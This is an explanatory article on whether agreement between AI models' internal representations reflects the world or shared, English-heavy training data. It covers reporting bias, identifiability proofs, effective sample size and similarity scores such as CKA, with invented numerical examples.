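# Shared and English-heavy training data as a confound in claims of universal representations

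## What claims of universal representations say

In research on artificial neural networks, a universality claim is the claim that different AI models, or one model working in several languages, develop the same internal representations because of something more general than their training data, perhaps the structure of the world or of thought in general. Researchers began comparing the internal representations of image models in the mid-2010s and found them often similar, though far from identical. Later comparisons of language models also found considerable similarity. However, most of those language models were trained on overlapping collections of web text, much of it English, and two models trained on the same pages could have similar representations for that reason alone.

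### Vectors and the relations among them

A model turns each input, such as a word, a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the model's representation of the input. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how to compare them. Suppose a toy model represents *dog* as (3, 1), *wolf* as (3, 2) and *jellyfish* as (−1, 3). On a graph, *dog* and *wolf* are one unit apart, and *jellyfish* is more than four units from both.

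Suppose a second model has *dog* at (−1, 3), *wolf* at (−2, 3) and *jellyfish* at (−3, −1). Every word's numbers have changed, and the second model's *dog* has the same numbers as the first model's *jellyfish*, so comparing the raw lists would pair the wrong animals. Yet the distances between the words are the same as before, because the second drawing is the first one rotated by a quarter turn. Real models differ in this way because training starts from random numbers and usually doesn't determine what each position in the vector represents. Two models' vectors may also contain different numbers of entries.

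Researchers therefore compare relations between items. They give both models the same items, make a table for each model of how close every item lies to every other, and check whether the two tables agree. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Closeness is often measured by the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying two vectors position by position and adding the results. In both toy models, the inner product is 11 for *dog* and *wolf*, 3 for *wolf* and *jellyfish*, and 0 for *dog* and *jellyfish*. Several scores condense a pair of tables into one number, and they can disagree.

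Claims that models share "the same representation" can be stronger or weaker. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that more capable models are more alike in which items they place near each other, but that this trend is much weaker when the distances must also match.

### Convergence between separate models

The best-known universality claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in a 2024 paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They wrote, "Neural networks, trained with different objectives on different data and modalities ..." A modality is a type of data, such as text or images.

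The hypothesis has two parts, and evidence for one need not support the other. Earlier researchers had suggested that all well-performing networks might represent things alike, and called this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Huh and colleagues add that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know outside objects only by their shadows. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models recover something of the objects that cast them. Huh and colleagues expect models to agree more as they get larger and train on more varied data and tasks.

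"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image models with varied designs and training sets and found that those that solved more test tasks had more similar representations. In a separate experiment, better language models had representations closer to those of image models. The paper also notes that models with different senses may never reach identical representations, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

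Phillip Isola, the senior member of the group, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the evidence of convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. The extent of the convergence is also disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores for the effect of model size and found that agreement on the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, while agreement on each item's near neighbours survived. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues in reply that the correction itself can make the overall agreement disappear.

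### One model, many languages

A different claim concerns representations within a single model. Researchers ask whether a model that handles French and Chinese has separate mechanisms for each language or one set of concepts for both. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes a recurring finding that many internal representations are language-agnostic, that is, inputs with the same meaning have similar representations regardless of language.

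The most widely read example is Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced which internal components became active. In each language, the same core components for smallness and oppositeness together activated a component for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of components shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Anthropic took this as a sign of "a kind of universal 'language of thought'", but cautioned that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

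Calling the shared concepts "universal" goes beyond what the experiment shows. One model learned all these languages in one training run, so it could reuse for French what it had learned from English. If English dominated the training text, the shared concepts could be English ones that the model applies to the other languages. Sharing inside one model also does not imply that a second model, trained on different text, would form the same concepts.

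### Features that recur

The third universality claim is about parts of representations. A feature here is a direction in a model's vectors, sometimes a single artificial neuron, that responds to a describable property of the input, such as a curved edge. A circuit is a group of connected features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they presented as speculative, one of which was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had found curve detectors in several image models with different designs, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that different features can respond to many of the same pictures, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would.

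Neurons are awkward units for such comparisons because many respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Later studies mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept.

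*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used such dictionaries to compare language models. It paired each feature of one model with the feature of the other that was active on the same text, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly. At middle layers of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, a measure that allows flexible linear matching gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Groups of features with related meanings often matched well too. In two small models of the Pythia family, features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. Features for countries passed the same test in the Pythia models but not in a comparison of two Gemma generations.

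These scores describe a selected minority of features. The researchers dropped duplicates, pairs that responded to punctuation or blank space, and pairs with no top word in common, which typically left about a fifth. Their main comparisons are also between models in the same family (Pythia, Gemma or Llama). Models in a family have the same developer, similar designs and very likely much of the same training text, so the result is a poor guide to what unrelated models would do.

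The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed, which sets the starting numbers for training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, the two runs shared only about 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, they shared 42%, and when the researchers trained nine autoencoders on it, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one run. Some of the unshared features had clear interpretations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's vectors but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

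The share of features that have a match in another training run varies widely between studies. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that a feature from one run had a close match in another about 75% of the time on average. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which counts two features as matching only if each is the other's nearest, reports less than 4% for some newer models. The matching rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches with a one-to-one rule. The two studies also used different models and dictionaries.

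Their study also makes the instability look less damaging. The features that failed to reappear mostly tracked surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same region of the vector space in every run, even though the individual features differed. A mismatch between two models' features is therefore weak evidence against universality unless it exceeds the mismatch between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

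### Why the question matters for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers look inside models for signs of dangerous behaviour, such as deception, that the models' outputs might hide. This work is slow, and its value depends on whether findings about one model hold for others. Olah and colleagues imagined that, if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for every new model. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Agreement that came from shared training data would be an intermediate case, in which findings would carry over to models trained on similar text but might fail for models trained on other data.

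A larger hope is that AI systems will share human concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), holds that most physical systems have compact summaries of the information that matters far away from them, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries. If that is right, people could expect to find many of their concepts in an AI system, which would make it much easier to specify what the system should do. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought this more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

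*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. The theorem assumes that both agents already make the same predictions about the same observations, so it cannot show that models trained on different data will agree. The paper's evidence that concepts converge in practice includes the work of Huh and colleagues. Doubts about the cause of that convergence therefore also apply to the safety argument.

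### Three explanations of agreement

Two newspapers might print the same account of a fire because the account is accurate, or because both bought it from one news agency. The agency is a confound, a second possible cause that could produce the same result by itself. The accounts might also match because both papers train their reporters to write up every fire to one template, which would make any two accounts of fires look alike.

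Agreement between AI models has three candidate explanations. The world-structure explanation is that the world itself has the structure the models represent. The shared-input explanation is that the models learned from the same documents, or from documents in one language or from one culture. The shared-design explanation is that they have similar architectures, objectives and training methods. More than one can be true at once, so the useful question is how much of the agreement each accounts for.

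Shared design can also make models resemble one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It reports that untrained models, whose parameters are random, resembled one another more than trained models did. The similarity between untrained models cannot come from the data or from the world. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that process text from left to right resembled one another, by one common score, more than any of them resembled a model that processes text in both directions. Design type predicted similarity better than developer or data source did. A second score did not separate the groups, and the researchers said they could not tell from their data whether shared training statistics or a "platonic"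 reading was the right explanation.

Shared input is harder to remove. Quanta Magazine points out that when several models learn from one dataset, the stronger ones may become more alike simply because they learn its quirks better. Agreement between models trained on different datasets would be better evidence for the world-structure explanation, and agreement between models trained on different types of data would be better still. But *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay critical of all these convergence claims, argues that even the most varied collection contains only what people chose to record with instruments they designed, so separate datasets may still share a human filter.

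## Why agreement among web-trained models does not settle the matter

The inference from agreement between models to the structure of the world has four steps.

1. Models that different groups trained separately represent the same items in similar ways.
2. Chance would not produce this much similarity, so the models must have something in common that causes it.
3. What they have in common is the world that their training data describe.
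4. Their shared representation therefore reflects the structure of that world.

Researchers dispute how similar the models are, but the weakest step in the argument for universal representations is attributing that similarity to the world. A language model has no contact with sheep, rivers or prices. People see and use these things and write about some of them, some of this writing reaches the web, and developers collect and filter it into a corpus, the text from which a model learns. Two models could agree because of anything they share along this chain, from the world to the corpus, and researchers can't tell from the agreement which link is responsible. Two models that learn from the same corpus will tend to agree even if it describes the world incorrectly.

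### An invented example

In an invented example, a country has 100 sheep, of which 95 are white and 5 are black. Because readers expect sheep to be white, writers there mention the colour of only 2% of the white sheep but 60% of the black ones. On average, that makes 1.9 mentions of white sheep and 3 of black sheep. Black therefore accounts for 61% of the colour mentions (3 out of 4.9), although only 5% of the sheep are black.

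Now suppose the country has millions of sheep in the same proportions. A researcher randomly splits all the documents about them into two halves and trains one model on each. If the models learn colours only from these mentions, both will wrongly treat black as the usual colour of sheep, and they will agree almost perfectly. More text would only bring both models' estimates closer to 61%.

A second country has the same mix of sheep, but its writers find black ones less remarkable. They mention the colour of 5% of the black sheep and, as in the first country, 2% of the white ones. Black accounts for 0.25 of every 2.15 mentions of colour, or 12%. A model trained on this text would disagree with the other two, showing that at least one of the corpora is misleading, which comparing the two halves of the first corpus could never have shown.

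Real text has the same kind of skew, which researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. It found that text mentions colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues point out that "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus. When they asked RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, for the colour of most bananas, it ranked green first.

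### From co-occurrence to the world

Huh and colleagues argue mathematically that models could converge on the statistics of the world itself. They present this as one possible account of the shared representation, and support it by comparing how colours are arranged in text, images and human perception.

The argument imagines a world made up of a sequence of separate events. A model has access only to observations of the events, such as pictures or words, and two observations co-occur if they fall within the same short stretch of time. The key quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

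PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

PMI is zero if a and b occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

The argument assumes a contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs put together at random. It scores each pair by the inner product of the two observations' vectors. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair really occurred together, and these odds depend on how much more often the pair co-occurs than chance would predict. So after perfect training, and if the world is smooth enough in a technical sense, the inner product equals the PMI of the two observations plus a constant.

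So far the argument concerns only observations. To extend it to events, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one, meaning that each event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one. Counting observations then gives the same result as counting events. The PMI of two words, or of two pictures, equals the PMI of the events that produced them, so a text model and an image model would arrive at the same table.

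Human writing violates the one-to-one assumption because many events leave no text, and different events can produce the same words. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) add in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that a lot of writing does not record an observation.

The damage from selective reporting follows from the definition of PMI. Suppose writers report events that combine a and b at the rate r(a, b). Let r(a) be their rate for all events that involve a, r(b) their rate for all events that involve b, and r their rate for events of every kind. Then:

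PMI in the text = PMI in the world + log [ r(a, b) × r / (r(a) × r(b)) ]

If writers reported 1% of every kind of event, the extra term would be log 1, which is zero, and the text would still have the right PMI values. The error arises when writers pay special attention to particular combinations, such as black sheep.

Calculating PMI for the sheep requires a second animal, so suppose the first country also has 100 goats, half white and half black, and writers mention the colour of 10% of the goats of each colour. Of the 200 animals, 55 are black, so chance would predict 27.5 black sheep. There are only 5, or 0.18 times as many, which gives a PMI of −1.7 (in natural logarithms). In the text, black sheep appear 1.14 times as often as chance would predict, which gives a PMI of +0.13. Every contrastive learner that trained perfectly on this text would therefore learn a positive association between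 blackness and sheep, although the association among the actual animals is negative.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when observation is one-to-one, not when it loses information or is partly random. As a starting point for a better version, they suggest that two models can agree only as far as their capacity and the information shared by their inputs allow. This would fit the facts better, but two bodies of text can share reporting habits as well as describe the same world, and either could make the models agree.

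"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues informally that models converge because, as data grows, a model that does well on its dataset also does better on "reality". The usual statistical guarantee is only that success on a large sample carries over to the population the sample came from. For a sample of web text, that population is web text. The paper also proposes that larger models are better at finding the best solution and that neural networks favour simple solutions. Both tendencies could make models agree, but they would do so just as well on a distorted corpus.

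### What identifiability theorems prove

Another branch of mathematics asks when a model's outputs determine its internal vectors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved such a theorem for a broad family of models that includes GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3. A model in this family computes a vector f(x) for the input x, such as the text so far, and has a vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as the next word. It turns their inner products into probabilities:

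P(y given x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all candidate outputs y′)

By the theorem, if two models assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, and their output vectors are varied enough, then one model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's, f₁(x) = A f₂(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

The short proof starts from the ratio of the probabilities that a model gives to two outputs, say "black" and "white". The sum in the denominator cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio is the inner product of f(x) with the difference between the two output vectors. Both models assign the same probabilities, so this inner product is the same in both. If f(x) has M entries, M suitable pairs of outputs give M equations, which are enough to calculate one model's f(x) from the other's. The condition that output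 vectors are varied enough ensures that none of the equations is redundant.

This proof does not depend on what the world is like. Two models that both give "black" a probability of 61% meet its conditions, and two models that both give it 5% meet them equally well. The theorem therefore helps to explain why models fitted to one distribution of text might agree, but it gives no reason to think that the distribution reflects the world accurately. It does not cover models fitted to different distributions. It also does not guarantee that two models will place the same items near each other, because a linear transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others.

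Real models also never assign exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024), in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, showed that two models with similar, nearly optimal training losses can have highly dissimilar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that even nearly equal probability distributions do not guarantee similar representations, and gives an example from models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The proof by Roeder and colleagues suggests that this happens because representations depend on ratios of probabilities, including the probabilities of very unlikely outputs. Lowering a word's probability from one in ten thousand to one in a million barely changes a model's average loss, but it changes the ratios involving that word by a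 factor of about 100.

A shared corpus does not make agreement inevitable, so where models do agree, something in their design or training has probably also pushed them towards the same solution. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* reports that wider networks, those with more units in each layer, agreed more. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves for two simple kinds of model that the training procedure or the objective determines which forms of agreement recur reliably across runs. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. Its comparison with untrained models supports the role of architecture but cannot show how much the data contributed.

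### How many models count as independent evidence

Claims of convergence often rest on large numbers of models, but those models may not be independent evidence. Anthropologists met this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1889 Edward Tylor, in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, tabulated the marriage and family customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often they occurred together. Naming a parent after the child coincided with a husband living with his wife's family 22 times, when about 11 would be expected by chance. Tylor hoped to use such counts to infer the causes that act on all of humanity.

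The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the peoples being compared might have inherited or borrowed their customs from a common source. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) reports that he regarded such cases as duplicate copies of one original. This difficulty, now called Galton's problem, still affects research. *From Text to Thought* notes that studies often treat Italy and Spain as independent cases, though 80% of their vocabularies overlap. Bromham and colleagues re-examined published links between parasites and culture in 50 countries. The links with authoritarianism, democracy and the number of languages became weak or disappeared once the researchers accounted for how closely related the countries were and how near they were to each other.

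Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective number of independent cases. If n cases all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent cases. With no correlation, the n cases count in full, and with perfect correlation they count as one. Fourteen models with a correlation of 0.8 count as 14/11.4, or about 1.2. Adding more such models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25.

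In this formula, r is the correlation between the models' errors (the ways their representations depart from the structure of the world), not the similarity between the representations themselves. Two perfectly accurate models would have very similar representations but no errors to correlate. Researchers therefore can't calculate r from a similarity score without already knowing how much of the similarity came from the world, which is what they are trying to find out. The value of 0.8 only illustrates how quickly additional models can stop adding independent evidence.

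### Results that both explanations predict

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, supports the same caution. A result favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the world-structure and shared-input explanations are equally likely, and treats them as rivals to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that two web-trained models have a 95% chance of turning out similar if the world-structure explanation is right, and an 85% chance if the shared-input explanation is right. These figures are invented too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so finding the similarity raises the probability of the world-structure explanation from 50% to only about 53%.

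Fourteen results of this strength would multiply to a useful ratio of about 4.7 if they were independent, but comparisons among models that share a corpus are not. Once the first pair turns out similar, both explanations make it very likely that the next pair will be too, so the next result adds little evidence.

A single test for which the explanations predict different results can achieve almost as much. Suppose two models with truly separate inputs would have an 80% chance of agreeing if the world-structure explanation were right, and a 20% chance if the shared-input explanation were right. Agreement would then raise the probability of the world-structure explanation from 50% to 80%, and disagreement would lower it to 20%.

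### Whether culture transmits the world's structure

One objection is that the world shapes human practice, so a corpus may transmit the world's structure as well as distort it. Ramidi and Scharp base their explanation of agreement on this idea. Words that people use together tend to name things that people encounter together. Someone describing a hike is likely to use "mountain", "trail" and "camping". Patterns in text are therefore indirect effects of patterns in the world, as humans experience it. The same applies to photographs and sound recordings, which would explain why models trained on different kinds of data can agree.

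The objection is sound, and even the sheep example supports it. No writer in either country mentions a green sheep, so both corpora correctly show that sheep are white or black, but they distort the proportion. Two models trained on the same corpus will agree on both the colours and the proportion, so their agreement does not show which is accurate. Comparing the two countries helps to separate them, because the colours stay the same while the proportion changes from 61% to 12%. The comparison still misses any distortion the countries share. Both corpora exaggerate the share of black sheep, since writers in both places mention the unusual colour more readily than the usual one.

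Ramidi and Scharp also give a case in which the world cannot be the direct source. In English text, "dragon" has a vector close to those of "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word for "dragon" is close to the Portuguese words for "serpent" and "monster", even though dragons do not exist. A defender of the world-structure explanation could reply that people imagined dragons by combining features of real animals. But English and Portuguese writers also drew on many of the same stories, so this may be Galton's problem again.

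### Whether more data averages the bias away

Size alone does not make local biases cancel out, although a second objection holds that a very large corpus contains enough viewpoints for this to happen. More text from the first country would only give a more precise estimate of the same 61%. Adding other sources helps only if their biases differ, and then only in proportion to their share. If each country supplied half of the sheep that writers could describe, black would account for 46% of the colour mentions. If the first country supplied nine tenths, as English might in a web corpus, the figure would be 59%.

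Huh and colleagues expect larger models to amplify bias less, provided that the training data are diverse and lose little information. They add that the models would still be biased, but that their biases would "more accurately reflect the data's biases", as happens in the sheep example.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Liu and colleagues, who asked language models of different sizes for the typical colours of 521 objects. For objects with one typical colour, guessing from counts in Google Books gave the right answer 44% of the time, and small models did no better. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were right just over 80% of the time. Across all the objects, as PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62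 to 0.60.

Large models therefore do not simply repeat the colour mentioned most often, as the models in the sheep example do. Liu and colleagues suggest that they might draw on longer passages that describe an object's usual colour, or learn that a word such as "most" signals what is typical. The study relied on Google Books, which is not the text these models trained on. It also tested the models' answers and not the arrangement of their vectors, so a model could answer that most sheep are white and still place "sheep" closer to "black" than the facts warrant.

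*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that captions leave out much of what people take for granted, and that this is a key reason why vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, struggle with some basic kinds of reasoning. Its scaling trends suggest that larger models or more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, though it cautions that such trends can break down at much larger scales. Asking caption writers to include the missing information showed more promise.

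*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) separates the effect of model size from that of training set size. With the training data held constant, a larger image component improved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, a test of robustness to bias, it helped about as often as it hurt, and accuracy on the worst-served group of images fell by about 4% on average. Models trained on more data did better on this test, and data quality also mattered. These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues if scale helps a model find facts that appear somewhere in the data but cannot supply what people consistently leave out.

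### Philosophical readings

Several papers from 2026 accept that models agree and examine what the agreement is about. Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate: that different representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first, which they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, and reject the last, partly because words such as "hot" and "good" may not refer to anything fundamental.

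This criticism partly targets a stronger claim than Huh and colleagues made. They use "reality" to mean the joint distribution of the events that generate the data, which need not be fundamental in a philosopher's sense. But the distinction between shared and accurate structure applies to their weaker claim too, because the two models trained on the first country's text share an inaccurate structure.

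*Reality and Practice* agrees with Huh and colleagues that models converge and about how to measure it, but disagrees about what they converge on. In their derivation, models converge on a co-occurrence statistic of whatever process generated the data. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics does not make this statistic an ideal object behind appearances. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, it proposes that models converge on human practice. On this view, people group things in ways that are useful to them, and the members of a group may resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing one feature. Words and images match because people use them together, within limits set by the physical world. The structure that models share reflects this practice at one time, and the practice changes. If so, models trained on the writing of different communities or periods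 should differ, probably most where the physical world limits people least.

Huh and colleagues leave some room for this reading. They write that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Under that definition, the derivation no longer depends on faithful reporting, but the "reality" on which a text-only model converges could be only the statistics of the text.

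*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a more general difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and sometimes when the person sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it could represent "dogs or horses in poor light". It also correlates with every step between the dog and the brain, such as the pattern of light that reaches the eye. Correlation alone cannot determine which of these the state represents.

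Similarity scores are built from correlations of this kind, so Landau and Keren conclude that the scores cannot settle what models represent either. The two sheep models' shared internal state might represent sheep, or what writers find worth mentioning about sheep, and the models would agree either way. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. The disjunction problem also applies to human minds, so it gives no special reason to doubt that AI models can represent the world.

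Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie what a state represents to its function. They recommend studying which parts of a model use a given state, and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task. For the sheep models, this would mean testing whether the link between "sheep" and "black" affects their estimates of how many sheep in a flock are black, or only their predictions of what a writer will mention next.

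## Measuring similarity and choosing the baselines

Most of the debate about convergence uses one of three similarity scores: centered kernel alignment (CKA), neighbour overlap and the rotation fit. These scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. For example, suppose Model A represents each of five animals by a single number: *dog* 0, *wolf* 2, *fox* 3, *cat* 5 and *jellyfish* 10. Model B is the same as Model A except that *jellyfish* is 40. Model C is the same as Model A except that *wolf* is 3 and *fox* is 2.

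### Three scores

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA. The calculation starts by centring each model's vectors, which means subtracting their average from each of them. The next step is a table for each model of the inner products between all pairs of items. If K(i, j) is the entry for items i and j in one table and L(i, j) the entry in the other, then:

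CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √[ Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² ]

The sums run over all pairs, including each item with itself. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating or reflecting a model's vectors, or scaling them all by the same factor, does not change CKA, and the two models' vectors can have different numbers of entries.

After centring, Model A's numbers are −4, −2, −1, 1 and 6, and Model C's are −4, −1, −2, 1 and 6. With only one number per item, CKA is calculated by multiplying the two models' numbers for each item, adding the results, squaring that total, and dividing by the product of the two models' sums of squares. For A and C this is 57² / (58 × 58), or 0.97. For A and B it is 238² / (58 × 1,138), or 0.86.

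CKA mostly reflects the few directions in which the items vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests this by deleting directions from a network's vectors, starting with those with the least variation. Almost all of them had to be deleted before CKA registered a larger difference than it does between two networks trained from different random seeds.

Neighbour overlap compares lists. For each item i, let N₁(i) and N₂(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the two models. Then, for n items:

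neighbour overlap = (1/n) × Σ (number of items in both N₁(i) and N₂(i)) / k

With k = 2 in Model A, *dog*'s neighbours are *wolf* and *fox*, *wolf*'s are *fox* and *dog*, *fox*'s are *wolf* and *cat*, *cat*'s are *fox* and *wolf*, and *jellyfish*'s are *cat* and *fox*. Model B has the same lists, so its overlap with A is 1. In Model C, the lists for *wolf*, *fox* and *jellyfish* each differ from A's by one animal, so 7 of the 10 neighbours match and the overlap is 0.7. The score ignores distances, so it would be the same with *jellyfish* at 40 or at 4,000. It also ignores the arrangement of items beyond the kth neighbour.

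The rotation fit looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one model's centred vectors, Y, as close as possible to the other's, X. Gröger and colleagues turn the remaining distance into a score:

rotation fit = 1 − ‖X − YQ‖ / ‖Y‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the best Q directly. On a line, Q can only leave the numbers unchanged or flip their signs, and here leaving them unchanged fits better. Model C's fit to Model A is 1 − √2/√58, or 0.81, and Model B's is 1 − √720/√1,138, or 0.20.

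| Compared with Model A | CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 2) | Rotation fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (*jellyfish* moved far away) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Model C (*wolf* and *fox* swapped) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the rotation fit requires vectors of equal length, a linear relation between the models and a way to pair up their items. The fit is closely related to comparing inner products. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models have roughly the same inner products, some rotation or reflection aligns them closely.

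*From Plato to Aristotle* orders such criteria by strength. Two models that agree exactly on all distances must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours. The reverse does not hold, and Model B is a counterexample. This ordering is guaranteed only for exact agreement. For example, Model C has a higher CKA than Model B but a lower neighbour overlap.

### Shuffled pairs and chance

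Unrelated representations rarely score zero. To estimate what they would score, researchers shuffle the pairing of items, so that one model's vector for *dog* might be paired with the other's vector for *cat*, and recalculate the score. Over all possible orders of the five animals, shuffled CKA averages 0.25 and shuffled neighbour overlap averages 0.5. Model C's overlap of 0.7 is therefore only 0.2 above the shuffled average.

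The average shuffled score for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for any pair of models, where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbours compared for each item. For CKA, it is √(p × q)/(n − 1), where p and q are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their vectors spread. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the average shuffled score for neighbour overlap is about 0.01. For CKA on the same items, it is 0.49 if both models have an effective dimension of 500.

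This matters for claims about scale because larger models usually have longer vectors. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure they call null calibration. They shuffle the items a few hundred times, using the same shuffle for all layers, and each time record the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then add the real score to this list and take the 95th percentile as a threshold, t. The calibrated score is

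(real score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the real score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the rotation fit, tested on a smaller set of pairings, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, as expected for a score whose chance level does not depend on model size. Calibration therefore removed much of the growth in CKA with capability, but all 204 pairings still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap.

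Some of the effect of vector length may be genuine. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that vectors with more dimensions can keep the directions for different attributes closer to perpendicular. The attributes then interfere less, so the inner products depend more on which attributes two items share. On this account, wider models are more alike partly because they represent the same attributes with less interference.

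### Relations or distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of items, while neighbour overlap covers only close ones. CKA also depends on how close items are, while neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these differences. It uses the minimum spanning tree as a global counterpart to neighbour overlap. This tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. For Model A, the tree is a chain that runs from *dog* through *wolf*, *fox* and *cat* to *jellyfish*. Model B has the same tree, even though it places *jellyfish* far from the other animals.

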